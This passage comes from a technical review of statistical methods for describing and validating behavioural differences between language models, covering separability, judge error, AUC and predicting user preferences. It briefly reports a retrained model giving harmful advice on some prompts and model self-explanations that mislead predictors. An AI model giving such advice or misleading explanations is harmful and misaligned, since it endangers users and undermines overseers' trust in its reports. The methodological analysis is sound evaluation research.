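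Most of the model comparisons used 1,000 prompts. If exactly one of the two models' answers has the trait on 10% of prompts, the standard error of the difference between the models' trait rates is √(0.10 / 1,000), or 1 percentage point. A description would then pass in the predicted direction about 16% of the time even if the models' true rates were the same. If the answers differ on half of the prompts, that chance rises to 33%.

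The accepted differences between two older models, LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B, ranged from 1.1 to 15.9 points. The description with the 1.1-point difference covered both answers that attempt a problematic request and answers that refuse one on ethical grounds, so the difference would be hard to interpret even if it were real.

The cut-off is harder to pass by luck when Jiang and colleagues compare one model with nine others, because they subtract the highest rate among the nine. Some of the differences they found were far too large to be chance. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with an enthusiastic phrase such as "Of course!" at a rate at least 50.9 percentage points higher than any of the other nine.

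A 1% cut-off would keep the retrained Qwen model's harmful advice, which scored 0.034, whereas VibeCheck's 5% cut-off would exclude it. With enough prompts, researchers can use a low cut-off and rely on the confidence interval to filter out differences due to chance.

### How judge errors change the score

So far the calculations have taken the verdicts as correct. Suppose instead that a judge recognises ties but, when there is a real difference, picks the right answer with probability q and the wrong one otherwise. If model A truly has more of the trait on a share W of pairs and model B on a share L, the judge will give A a share of qW + (1 − q)L and B a share of qL + (1 − q)W. The difference is:

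observed score = (2q − 1) × true score

A judge who is right 75% of the time halves every score, and a judge who guesses reduces every score to 0. A low score may therefore mean that the models are alike or that the judge is poor.

Kappa gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. In the earlier calculation with two equally accurate judges, balanced verdicts and independent mistakes, kappa was (2q − 1)², so the true score is multiplied by the square root of kappa. At VibeCheck's minimum kappa of 0.2, a true score of 0.10 would appear as 0.045, and the descriptor would fail the separability test. At a kappa of 0.51, the average for the main Chatbot Arena list, it would appear as 0.071. A vaguely worded descriptor that barely passes the agreement test therefore needs a true score of at least 0.11 to pass the separability test.

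Combining two such judges, as VibeCheck does, doesn't reduce the shrinkage, because q² − (1 − q)² is again 2q − 1. It does make the score less noisy, since disagreements between the judges are scored as zero instead of becoming errors.

If researchers know q from a labelled sample, they can divide the observed score by 2q − 1 to estimate the true one. This works only if the judge is equally accurate for both models. Suppose each model has more of the trait on half of the pairs, so the true score is 0. If the judge is right 90% of the time when A should win but 70% of the time when B should, the observed score is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A biased judge can therefore create a false difference, and more data will only make it look more certain.

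Kempf and colleagues found a case where the choice of judge changed which model appeared to show a behaviour more often. They used two Gemini models to judge which of two versions of Google's Gemma more often assumed that the user was a woman. On English prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked one version and Gemini 3 Flash picked the other, though neither difference was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also inconsistent. It labelled one answer containing the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user, but not another answer containing the same phrase.

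### Model-matching accuracy

Several weak descriptors can identify a model together even if none can do so alone. VibeCheck measures this with model-matching accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which its classifier identifies the right model from the verdicts alone. Random guessing would score 50%.

A single descriptor's score, s, can be converted to the same scale. If a classifier follows the verdict and picks at random when there is a tie, its accuracy is (1 + |s|) / 2. A score at the 0.05 cut-off gives an accuracy of only 52.5%, and a score of 0.40 gives 70%.

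Dunlap and colleagues report these results for VibeCheck. On Chatbot Arena they also tested GPT-4o's preset list of ten generic traits.

| Data | VibeCheck's descriptors | Preset list |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 80.3% | 72.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, science and coding | 68.7% | 65.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, writing and chat | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| News summaries | 71.3% | not tested |
| Mathematics problems | 97.1% | not tested |
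| Image captions | 99.1% | not tested |

Dunlap and colleagues plot the separability scores for the full Chatbot Arena data on a scale that runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, so the best single descriptor could identify the model at most about 70% of the time. Using the full list adds another ten points. Much of this gain comes from the extra rounds of proposals, since accuracy after the first round was 68.7%, lower than with the preset list.

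The advantage over the preset list is clear only on the full data, where the gap is 8.2 percentage points. On the two smaller sets the gaps are 2.8 and 2.2 points, and the margin of error for each comparison is about 7 points if the two accuracies are treated as independent. Both lists were tested on the same pairs, so a pair-by-pair comparison would be more precise, but Dunlap and colleagues did not publish one. It is therefore unclear whether looking at the answers first made the list more distinctive for those types of prompt.

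Descriptors can tell two models apart accurately without being insightful. In the mathematics data, Llama-3-405B tended to divide its solutions with headings such as "## Step 1", while GPT-4o wrote continuous text. Searching for that heading might distinguish the models nearly as well as VibeCheck's five descriptors.

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web search. It develops a list of 23 ways in which agents' behaviour can vary, including when they ask the user questions and whether they state their assumptions, and tests the list on 408 records of eight models working on 17 new tasks. The classifier, which predicts which model produced a record, was trained on 16 tasks and tested on the remaining one, and this was repeated until every task had been used for testing. This is stricter than VibeCheck's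 split, in which the training and test prompts come from the same source.

Song and colleagues also tested two existing lists, one of human values and one of agents' actions:

| List | Model-matching accuracy | Gap | Label diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHabit's 23 behaviours | 92.2% | 0.114 | 0.653 |
| Schwartz's ten human values | 72.8% | 0.047 | 0.491 |
| Act-ONOMY's 46 agent actions | 87.2% | 0.044 | 0.387 |

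The gap is how much more often two runs of the same model receive the same label than runs of two different models do on the same task. Label diversity is higher when judges use the labels more evenly. Song and colleagues include label diversity because a label given to nearly every record does little to distinguish models, however well judges agree on it.

The list of values and the list of actions have almost the same gap, but their model-matching accuracies differ by 14 points. One likely reason is that the gap averages over every item on a list, whereas a classifier can rely on the few items that distinguish the models. The list of actions is also more than four times as long, which gives the classifier more items to use. High model-matching accuracy therefore shows that a list contains enough information to identify a model, but not that a typical item on it is informative.

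Jiang and colleagues score a whole list by its coverage, the share of prompts on which at least one description is true of the target model's answer and of no other model's. Coverage requires no classifier, but adding a description can never lower it, even if the judge applies that description at random. A long list of poor descriptions can therefore have high coverage. By contrast, descriptions with random verdicts do not, on average, raise held-out model-matching accuracy.

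### AUC

Some systems score each answer separately instead of comparing two. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* does this and measures separation with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from one model scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the other, counting ties as half.

Suppose three answers from model A score 80, 60 and 40 for friendliness, and three from model B score 70, 40 and 20. There are nine ways to pair an answer from A with one from B. A's answer scores higher in six of them, lower in two and the same in one. The tie counts as half, so AUC is 6.5 / 9 = 0.72.

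AUC equals Zhong and colleagues' classification accuracy, calculated from separate scores. Across all possible pairs, the share of wins minus the share of losses is therefore 2 × AUC − 1, or 0.44 in the example. On this scale, VibeCheck's cut-off of 0.05 corresponds to an AUC of 0.525.

The system accepts a description if the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group's scores tend to be higher than another's, shows a significant difference after correcting for the number of descriptions tested. In five comparisons between original and modified models, the weakest descriptions to pass had average AUCs of 0.577 to 0.618. These correspond to separability scores of about 0.15 to 0.24, so the test was much stricter in practice than a cut-off score of 0.05.

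Scoring each answer separately makes it easy to add a third model, because the judge does not have to compare every pair of models again. It also preserves differences of degree that a three-way verdict loses. But the judge has to apply the same scale to every answer, and AUC compares answers to different prompts. An answer to a riddle will probably score higher for humour than an answer about tax law, whichever models wrote them. This variation between prompts can hide a small difference between models that would be obvious if the judge compared their answers to the same riddle.

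AUC also stays close to 0.5, the chance level, when the behaviour is rare. If 3.4% of one model's answers contain harmful advice and none of the other's do, AUC is only 0.517.

### Large scores that mean little

A description can separate two models well without being worth reporting. Zhong et al. (2023) give an extreme example. If the goal is to find out how high-scoring essays differ in style from low-scoring ones, "achieves higher scores" has a perfect validity of 1 but provides no information about style. They therefore had people or language models rate each description's relevance to the user's goal as 0, 1 or 2.

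Kempf and colleagues had three language models rate, from 1 to 5, how interesting each difference would be if true. The retrained Qwen model's shorter answers received 1.67, and its harmful advice received 2.67. Their separability scores were in the opposite order, at 0.730 and 0.034 respectively. The ratings also have problems, since the broader description of the harmful advice received 4.33.

Redundant descriptors are harder to notice, because each one can have a high kappa and a high separability score. Three of the seven descriptors in VibeCheck's list for science and coding prompts are "Engagement and Enthusiasm", "Interactivity and Engagement" and "Tone and Enthusiasm". Human readers had found that ChatGPT's answers are longer and more detailed than people's, and three of the ten descriptors that distinguish the two correspond to this single difference. Counting descriptors therefore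 exaggerates how many ways two models differ.

Redundancy among descriptors also limits model-matching accuracy. If three descriptors each identify the model 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they are three names for the same trait, the vote is right only 70% of the time.

VibeCheck looks for duplicates by comparing the wording of descriptors before it has any verdicts. The system that uses AUC instead scores the same set of answers on every description, groups the descriptions whose scores rise and fall together, and keeps a few from each group. This can detect duplicates with quite different wording, but it can also merge distinct traits that happen to occur together in one model, such as friendliness and humour in Llama. Checking whether the scores still move together in other models' answers would help to distinguish duplicates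 from distinct traits.

Different traits often occur together because of answer length. The retrained Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 496 for the original. Longer answers have more room for examples, caveats, headings and jokes, so a judge may find more of all of them in the original model's answers. Length also affects Ghosh and colleagues' measure. On two of their benchmarks, the instructions set no length limit, and some of the highest separability values arose because one model wrote much more than the other.

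One way to check whether answer length explains the score is to calculate it separately for pairs where model A's answer is longer and pairs where model B's is, then average the two results. Suppose A's answer is longer in 160 of 200 pairs, and the judge always finds more examples in the longer answer. The overall score is (160 − 40) / 200 = 0.60, but the separate scores are 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is, so their average is 0. The descriptor distinguishes the models only by the length of their answers. If A also tended to give more examples than B in answers of similar length, the average would be above 0.

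Removing the effect of length matters when the descriptor is supposed to explain how a model writes, or when a developer wants to know what to change. Researchers shouldn't always remove it, because users benefit from extra examples even when a model gives more of them only because its answers are longer.

### Dependence on the prompts

A separability score for two models depends on the prompts used to measure it. Humour and emotional tone separated Llama from its rivals more on writing prompts than on science and coding prompts, while logical rigour separated them more on science and coding prompts.

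If a trait can appear only on some prompts, its overall score is the share of those prompts multiplied by its score on them. For example, if humour is relevant to 20% of prompts and scores 0.50 on those, its overall score is 0.10, which passes VibeCheck's cut-off. If humour is relevant to only 5% of prompts, its overall score is 0.025 and it fails, although neither model has changed. A trait that is relevant to fewer than 5% of prompts cannot reach the cut-off even if it separates the models perfectly on those prompts.

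This helps to explain why Kempf and colleagues' methods missed a behaviour they knew was there. One version of Gemma had learned to assume its user was a woman. The assumption appeared when they asked it what to wear to a wedding, but a language model rated only 57 of their 1,000 ordinary user prompts as likely to bring it out. Even on those 57, Gemma rarely made the assumption, and did so no more often than the original model.

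Researchers can deal with this by reporting scores for each type of prompt, or by testing a description on prompts unlike the ones that suggested it. The system that uses AUC takes the second approach: it groups prompts by topic, generates a description from one group, and calculates AUC on held-out prompts from that group and on prompts from the others. For a model with edited factual knowledge, descriptions based on one set of sentence openings had an average AUC of 0.709 within their own groups and 0.608 on the others. These correspond to separability scores of 0.42 and 0.22, so about half of the separation disappeared when the topic changed.

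Song and colleagues built behavioural profiles of 18 models from 86 everyday tasks, then split the tasks into two sets and profiled each model separately on each. A model's profile from one set could still be matched to its profile from the other, which is good evidence that the profiles reflect the models and not just the tasks.

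## Predicting which answer people prefer

A descriptor can pass the agreement and separability tests and still name something users don't care about, so VibeCheck also measures how well the verdicts predict people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, the verdicts predict about 60% of votes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

### From verdicts to a predicted vote

VibeCheck predicts votes with the same kind of logistic regression that it uses to identify models, based on a weighted sum of the verdicts:

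L = α + β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₖvₖ

v₁ to vₖ are the verdicts on a pair (1, 0 or −1), β₁ to βₖ are the coefficients, and α is a constant. L is the log-odds that the user prefers model A's answer, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−L), so L = 0 means 50%. Fitting the regression finds the coefficients that make the votes in the training data most probable.

Suppose the coefficients are 0.4 for humour, 0.3 for formatting and −0.5 for comments on ethics, and α is 0. If Llama's answer is funnier and the two answers tie on the other traits, L is 0.4 and Llama has a 60% chance of winning the vote. If its answer instead has more formatting but comments more on ethics, and the two tie on humour, L is −0.2 and the chance is 45%. The classifier predicts that the answer with the higher probability will win. Preference prediction accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which this prediction matches the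 vote.

If the other verdicts stay the same, raising one verdict by 1 multiplies the odds by e^β, where β is that verdict's coefficient. A coefficient of 0.4 therefore turns even odds into odds of about 1.5 to 1. On the full Chatbot Arena data, none of VibeCheck's coefficients is larger than about 0.5, so no single descriptor raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to more than about 62%.

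The p-value of a coefficient is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from 0 if the true coefficient were 0. It depends on the coefficient's standard error. For a descriptor that applies to a share f of n pairs and is unrelated to the other descriptors, the standard error is roughly 2 / √(n × f) when the contests are close to even. With 839 training pairs and f = 0.5, this is 0.10, so a coefficient has to reach about 0.19 for a p-value below 0.05. With the 278 training pairs for writing prompts and the same f, it has to reach about 0.33.

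With enough data, even a small effect can have a small p-value. With 100,000 pairs, a coefficient of 0.02 would have a p-value of about 0.03, but it would raise the predicted chance that an answer is preferred only from 50% to 50.5%.

### Results on Chatbot Arena

Dunlap and colleagues report the accuracy of their descriptors after one and three rounds of proposals, and that of GPT-4o's preset list.

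| Prompts | Test pairs | Pairs won by Llama | VibeCheck, one round | VibeCheck, three rounds | Preset list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 839 | 50% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| Science and coding | 347 | 44% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 58.4% |
| Writing and chat | 277 | 57% | 60.6% | 62.0% | 59.5% |

The paper's abstract gives VibeCheck's accuracy as 61%, but the results table shows 61.1% as the accuracy of the preset list. The margin of error on the full data is about 3 percentage points, so both lists are clearly more accurate than guessing, but the data don't clearly show which list is better.

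The introduction's claim that VibeCheck outperforms the preset list at predicting preferences holds only for writing prompts, where the lead is 2.5 points and the margin of error for each figure is almost 6. Reading the answers first made the descriptors better at identifying the model, but not measurably better at predicting votes. The extra rounds, which target errors in identifying the model, had the same result.

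The regression also has no category for ties. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), an analysis by the group that ran Chatbot Arena, reports that 631 of 1,959 contests between Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus ended in a tie. The accuracies therefore describe only the users who had a preference, and they would probably be lower if the classifier also had to predict ties.

The coefficients suggest that Arena users tended to prefer answers with more formatting and humour and fewer comments on ethics, all of which were typical of Llama. Dunlap and colleagues believe this explains part of Llama's high ranking.

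### Writing and science prompts

The verdicts predicted votes correctly more often on writing prompts (62.0%) than on science and coding prompts (57.3%). Dunlap and colleagues explain this by saying that users judge answers about code or mathematics mainly on whether they are right, which descriptors of style don't measure. This is plausible, but the 4.7-point gap has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the accuracies alone do not establish a real difference.

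For the preset list, the coefficients differed between writing and science prompts. Humour and expressive emotion were associated with winning on writing prompts and with losing on science prompts. Logical rigour was the strongest predictor on science prompts but had almost no effect on writing prompts.

A single regression on all prompts averages these opposite effects. If humour had a coefficient of 0.4 on writing prompts and −0.4 on an equal number of science prompts, the pooled coefficient would be close to 0, and humour would look irrelevant even though users cared about it in both settings. Researchers can avoid this by fitting a separate regression for each type of prompt, although this makes the standard errors larger.

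### Comparison with simple baselines

VibeCheck's accuracy is impressive only if a simpler rule would do worse. The simplest rule here ignores the answers and always picks the model that wins more often. The next table compares this rule's accuracy with VibeCheck's after the final round.

| Data | VibeCheck | Always pick the more popular model | Guess the model from the verdicts, then pick the more popular one |
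|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 59.3% | 50% | 50% |
| Chatbot Arena, science and coding | 57.3% | 56% | 52% |
| Chatbot Arena, writing and chat | 62.0% | 57% | 54% |
| News summaries | 61.4% | 71% | 59% |
| Mathematics problems | 72.8% | 76% | 74% |
| Image captions | 89.0% | 80% | 79% |

On the news summaries, VibeCheck's accuracy is 10 points below that of always picking Command X. This comparison may be unfair, depending on how the pairs were ordered. If Command X's answer always came first, the regression's constant, α, could capture that model's usual advantage, and the regression should have reached about 71% without using any verdicts. If the order was random, the constant doesn't help, and the classifier can favour Command X only if the verdicts help identify which answer is Command X's.

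The second possibility is more likely. The model-matching classifier has to decide whether the first answer came from A or B. That task makes sense only if the order varies, and an accuracy of 61.4% would be strange if the order were fixed. But Dunlap and colleagues do not say how they ordered the pairs when predicting preferences.

The last column estimates how accurate a classifier could be if it relied only on recognising the model. It combines model-matching accuracy with the popular model's win rate. For summaries, the verdicts identify the model 71.3% of the time and Command X wins 71.1% of the time, so the classifier would be right on 0.713 × 0.711 + 0.287 × 0.289 = 59% of pairs. The calculation assumes that a model wins equally often whether or not the classifier recognises it.

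By this standard, the verdicts on summaries and mathematics problems may predict preferences only by indicating which model wrote the answer, because VibeCheck's accuracies are within 3 points of the estimates and the margins of error are 5 to 6 points. On the captions and the full Chatbot Arena data, the verdicts clearly add predictive information beyond the model's identity.

Ties can also shift the chance level. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, compared two metrics for search results on 185 contests in which exactly one metric agreed with human graders. The newer metric agreed in 72.4% of these. Chance was about 53% rather than 50%, because the older metric tied more often and a tie cannot match anyone's choice.

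### Preferences from model judges

VibeCheck's best result was 89.0%, on captions. The preferences for the captions, summaries and mathematics problems came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the paper describes some traits in these datasets as correlated with "human preference".

The two judges were instructed to consider depth, creativity and level of detail, among other things, which helps to explain the high figure. VibeCheck's descriptors for the captions include creative writing and descriptive richness, so the regression was partly picking up criteria the judges had been given. To save money, Dunlap and colleagues also compared the captions without showing the image, which left little basis for preferring the more accurate one.

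On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o judged its own answers against Llama's and chose its own 76% of the time. Both models had solved all of these problems, so the preference had to come from presentation or from a bias towards GPT-4o's own style.

### How predictable people are

No classifier can predict every vote, because people who see the same two answers often disagree. Chatbot Arena normally records one vote per pair, so nobody can measure how often people disagree in VibeCheck's data. A rough estimate comes from a set of Arena contests about images, in which experts judged 100 of the pairs again. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original users on 72% and with one another on 77%.

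Suppose two users also agree on 72% of pairs. The best possible accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread:

- If users split in the same proportion on every pair, 83% of them must prefer the same answer (0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72). A perfect classifier would pick that answer and be right 83% of the time.
- If users are unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, they also agree on 72% (0.44 + 0.56 / 2). A perfect classifier would then be right only 72% of the time.

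Every other pattern gives a ceiling between these two. In general, if two users agree on a fraction *a* of pairs, the ceiling lies between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2. With a ceiling of 72% to 83%, VibeCheck's accuracy of 59.3% would achieve between 28% and 42% of the possible improvement over guessing.

Agreement also depends on which pairs of answers people compare. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), six graduate students compared answers to programming problems and agreed 94% of the time on the original problems. The researchers had selected comparisons that were easy to judge, and agreement was lower on a few longer ones. Agreement measured on one dataset is therefore only a guide to the highest accuracy to expect when predicting preferences on another.

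Another way to estimate the ceiling is to train the best available black-box model on the same votes. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, using human preference datasets that included Chatbot Arena. They measured AUC, which here is the probability that the model scores a random pair in which the first answer won higher than a random pair in which it lost. The black-box model averaged 0.766, and a regression on traits that people can interpret averaged 0.672. The interpretable traits therefore captured about two-thirds of the black-box model's improvement over the chance level of 0.5. A better black-box model might score higher, so 0.766 is a lower bound on the ceiling.

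Some disagreement between annotators is predictable. In one of these datasets, most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A model with one coefficient for everybody treats such differences in taste as noise. Learning a separate coefficient for each annotator from 16 of their conversations improved AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1%.

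### Why a coefficient is not a cause

A positive coefficient for humour means that funnier answers win more often when the other verdicts are equal. Adding a joke would not necessarily win votes, because the funnier answers may have had something else in common.

Correctness is the most obvious possible confounder. In Itzhak and colleagues' survey of 51 mostly technical users, 92% said they judge models' answers on correctness, and 59% said clarity. Suppose users choose the correct answer 80% of the time, regardless of how detailed it is, and the more detailed answer is correct in 70% of pairs. The more detailed answer will then win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of votes. A regression without a measure of correctness would give detail a coefficient of 0.49, about as large as any on VibeCheck's main list, even though adding detail to an answer would not win it more votes. With 839 pairs, the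 coefficient's p-value would be far below 0.001.

Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give nearly the same example. A larger sample does not solve it and only makes the estimate of the misleading coefficient more precise.

*SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from features inside a language model. On TruthfulQA, a dataset about whether answers are true, one of the ten most predictive features was labelled "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". The paper groups this feature with others for judging whether a statement is correct, but a reader who saw only the label might conclude that the preferences were about humour.

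The effects of correlated descriptors are hard to separate. If the friendlier answer is usually also the less formal one, few pairs help show which of the two traits matters. When the verdicts on two descriptors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2.3 times as large as if they were uncorrelated. In the earlier example, a coefficient would have to reach 0.44 instead of 0.19 for a p-value below 0.05. Both descriptors could therefore be non-significant even if together they predict votes well. Removing one might make the other significant, but would not show which one users respond to.

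A company that only wants to forecast which of two existing models its users will choose can rely on correlations, as long as the prompts and users stay similar. But a developer who wants to know what to change in a model needs to know what causes users' preferences.

### Controlling for length and style

The first remedy is to measure the suspected alternative explanations and add them to the regression. Movva and colleagues do this for length. They start from the votes rather than from a comparison of two models. A sparse autoencoder finds 32 features that describe how the two answers in a pair differ, and a language model names each one after seeing five examples. A separate regression for each feature, z, then includes the difference in word count:

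L = α + βz + γ × (difference in length)

The features are standardised, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^β. (The paper mistakenly says "log-odds".) Because β is hard to picture, Movva and colleagues also report how much having the trait changes an answer's predicted win rate when its length stays the same.

| Votes from | Trait | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
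| Chatbot Arena | headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF (annotators rating helpfulness and harmlessness) | goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| Reddit | informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators discussing values) | emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Movva and colleagues' method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), which had a language model compress preference data into written principles. The earlier method missed the dislike of refusals on Chatbot Arena, for example.

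That dislike may help explain one of VibeCheck's results. Arena users preferred answers with fewer comments on ethics, but refusals often include ethical explanations, so users may have been voting against refusals rather than ethical remarks as such. Neither paper tests this, but repeating VibeCheck's regression without the pairs that contain a refusal would be an easy check. Movva and colleagues ran a similar check for a related trait, avoiding sexual content. Arena users also voted against answers with this trait, and removing all pairs with an explicit refusal did not change the effect.

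The same trait can have opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) lists attention to ethical considerations among the features associated with preferred answers, whereas VibeCheck found the opposite on Chatbot Arena. A finding that "users prefer humour" is therefore incomplete without specifying which users and which prompts.

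Controlling for length does not rule out other explanations. Annotators probably rejected answers that mentioned sustainability because they strayed from the topic, rather than out of hostility to environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, and 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. To limit the influence of correctness, Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. They state that they cannot be sure any of their features causally affects preferences.

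Some influences on which answer people prefer are not in the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking of models based on users' votes that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. If one model answers faster and also jokes more, a regression on descriptors alone could attribute the effect of speed to the jokes.

As with separability, controlling for length can remove part of the effect researchers want to measure, such as the benefit of examples that make an answer longer. Reporting the coefficient with and without the control shows how much the control changes it.

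### Rewriting answers to change one trait

An experiment gives better evidence than controlling for any list of variables. Researchers would take an existing answer, change one trait, and ask people to choose between the two versions. Both versions would then have the same facts, author and prompt.

Formatting is the easiest trait to test, because a program can strip the bold type and headings from Llama's answers without changing the words. Humour is harder to test, because a language model asked to add a joke may also make the answer longer, friendlier or less accurate. The judges would therefore have to compare the two versions on all the other descriptors to confirm that only humour had changed. A second rewrite that does not change the humour would show whether rewording alone wins or loses votes.

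Such an experiment needs many votes if the effect is small. A coefficient of 0.2 implies that the changed answer will win about 55% of the time, and researchers need about 780 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual significance level. If the changed answer wins only half of the votes, the coefficient probably reflects something other than the trait.

Itzhak and colleagues ran this type of experiment on prompts instead of answers. They rewrote programming problems to suit four imaginary users, such as a beginner and an advanced developer, and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. They used neutral paraphrases of the same problems as the control.

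| GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B | Original prompt | Neutral paraphrase | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The paraphrases barely changed the results, so rewording alone cannot explain the reversal for the beginner. But personalising a prompt changed its length, context, constraints and requested style together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Agreement between people and the model judges on personalised prompts was also too low to confirm that real beginners would have made the same choices.

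Movva and colleagues instead changed the votes, reversing up to 1,000 Arena votes in which the user had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. They then trained a model on the edited data to predict preferences. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its other abilities did not measurably change. This shows that training on the original votes had made the model favour unsafe answers. It does not show why users cast those votes. But a model trained on votes can learn to favour a trait that merely accompanies what people like, so a descriptor that predicts preferences can matter to a developer even if the trait it describes does not cause those preferences.

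## Predicting new behaviour and informing a reader

A descriptor can also matter to a developer when it predicts almost no votes. Kempf and colleagues found that the retrained Qwen model gave harmful advice on only 3.4% of prompts. Suppose users compared that model with the original and always voted against the harmful answer. A classifier with only this descriptor would be right on those pairs and at chance on the rest, for an accuracy of 51.7%. A developer would still want to know about the harmful advice before releasing the model, and someone who tried the model on 20 prompts would have about a 50% chance of seeing none.

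An automatically generated description of a model's behaviour is useful if it helps readers predict what the model will do. Researchers test this by giving the description to a person or another model and asking them to recognise or predict the described model's answers.

### Recognising and foreseeing answers

In a recognition test, the reader gets the description and some finished answers, and decides which model wrote them. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* uses this kind of test when its judge model scores single responses. A foresight test is harder because the reader has to predict an answer before seeing it. For example, the description "gives harmful advice" helps a reader recognise a harmful answer, but not work out which prompts will produce one.

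Readers can often guess correctly without any description, so both tests need a baseline. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a common procedure for explanations of single answers. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question. It predicts the model's answer to the changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation is judged only by how much it improves the predictions.

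Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this improvement by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues had 18 models make binary decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. The explanations helped other models predict decisions on similar cases, with normalised gains (the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that was achieved) of 11% to 37%. (A rise from 80% to 85%, for example, is 5 of a possible 20 points, or 25%.) But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong.

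How much an explanation improves prediction also depends on the reader. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger judge could already predict more of the answers without explanations.

Some readable descriptions do not help a reader predict a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that put a model's internal activity into words. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions over those it made from the conversation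 alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. Most descriptors similarly name a behaviour without the conditions that bring it out.

A description may also predict well only because it fits every model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations. One recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, for each of many academic subjects. The models then predicted these rates after seeing the exact test questions:

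| Prediction | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models therefore showed no special knowledge of their own behaviour when predicting it. In a separate comparison, an outside model that read a record of a model's past behaviour predicted that model's behaviour better (0.28) than the model itself did with the same record (0.19). This is encouraging for descriptors, which also come from outside observers, but it doesn't show whether a particular descriptor is specific to its model. Researchers could test that by giving some readers a description of a different model and checking whether those readers predict less accurately.

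### VERBA: predicting where two models differ

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) applied a foresight test to descriptions of how two models differ. The models were small classifiers, not language models. They predicted whether someone would donate blood, whether a patient had diabetes, or which of four ratings a car deserved. The classifiers in each pair had similar accuracy but disagreed on a chosen share of cases, usually 20% to 25%.

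A language model read a sample of cases with both classifiers' predictions and described where they diverged. Its instructions asked for numerical ranges instead of words such as "high". Llama 3.3 70B then received the description, new cases and one classifier's predictions, and had to work out the other classifier's predictions. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash's descriptions of decision trees, which are classifiers made of if-then rules:

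| Data | All cases | Cases where the trees agree | Cases where they differ | All cases, if Gemini also saw the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 83% | 86% | 70% | 90% |
| Diabetes | 78% | 89% | 56% | 91% |
| Cars | 68% | 71% | 58% | 85% |
| Copying the known prediction | 75–80% | 100% | 0% | 75–80% |

The last row is not in the paper, where the only baseline is random guessing (50% with two classes and 25% with four). Copying is a much stronger baseline. The trees agree on 75% to 80% of cases, so a reader with no description can reach that accuracy by assuming that they always agree. The descriptions without the rules do only slightly better than copying on blood donors, and worse on cars.

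Overall accuracy understates how useful the descriptions are, though, because copying the known prediction never identifies a disagreement. On the blood donor data, Llama was right in 70% of the cases where the trees differed. It departed from the known prediction in 14% of the cases where they agreed, and departing at random at that rate would have made it right in only 14% of the cases where they differed.

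It is less clear that the description explains Llama's success, because Doda and colleagues report no run without a description. If one tree made an odd prediction for a patient, Llama might have predicted from general knowledge that the other tree would disagree.

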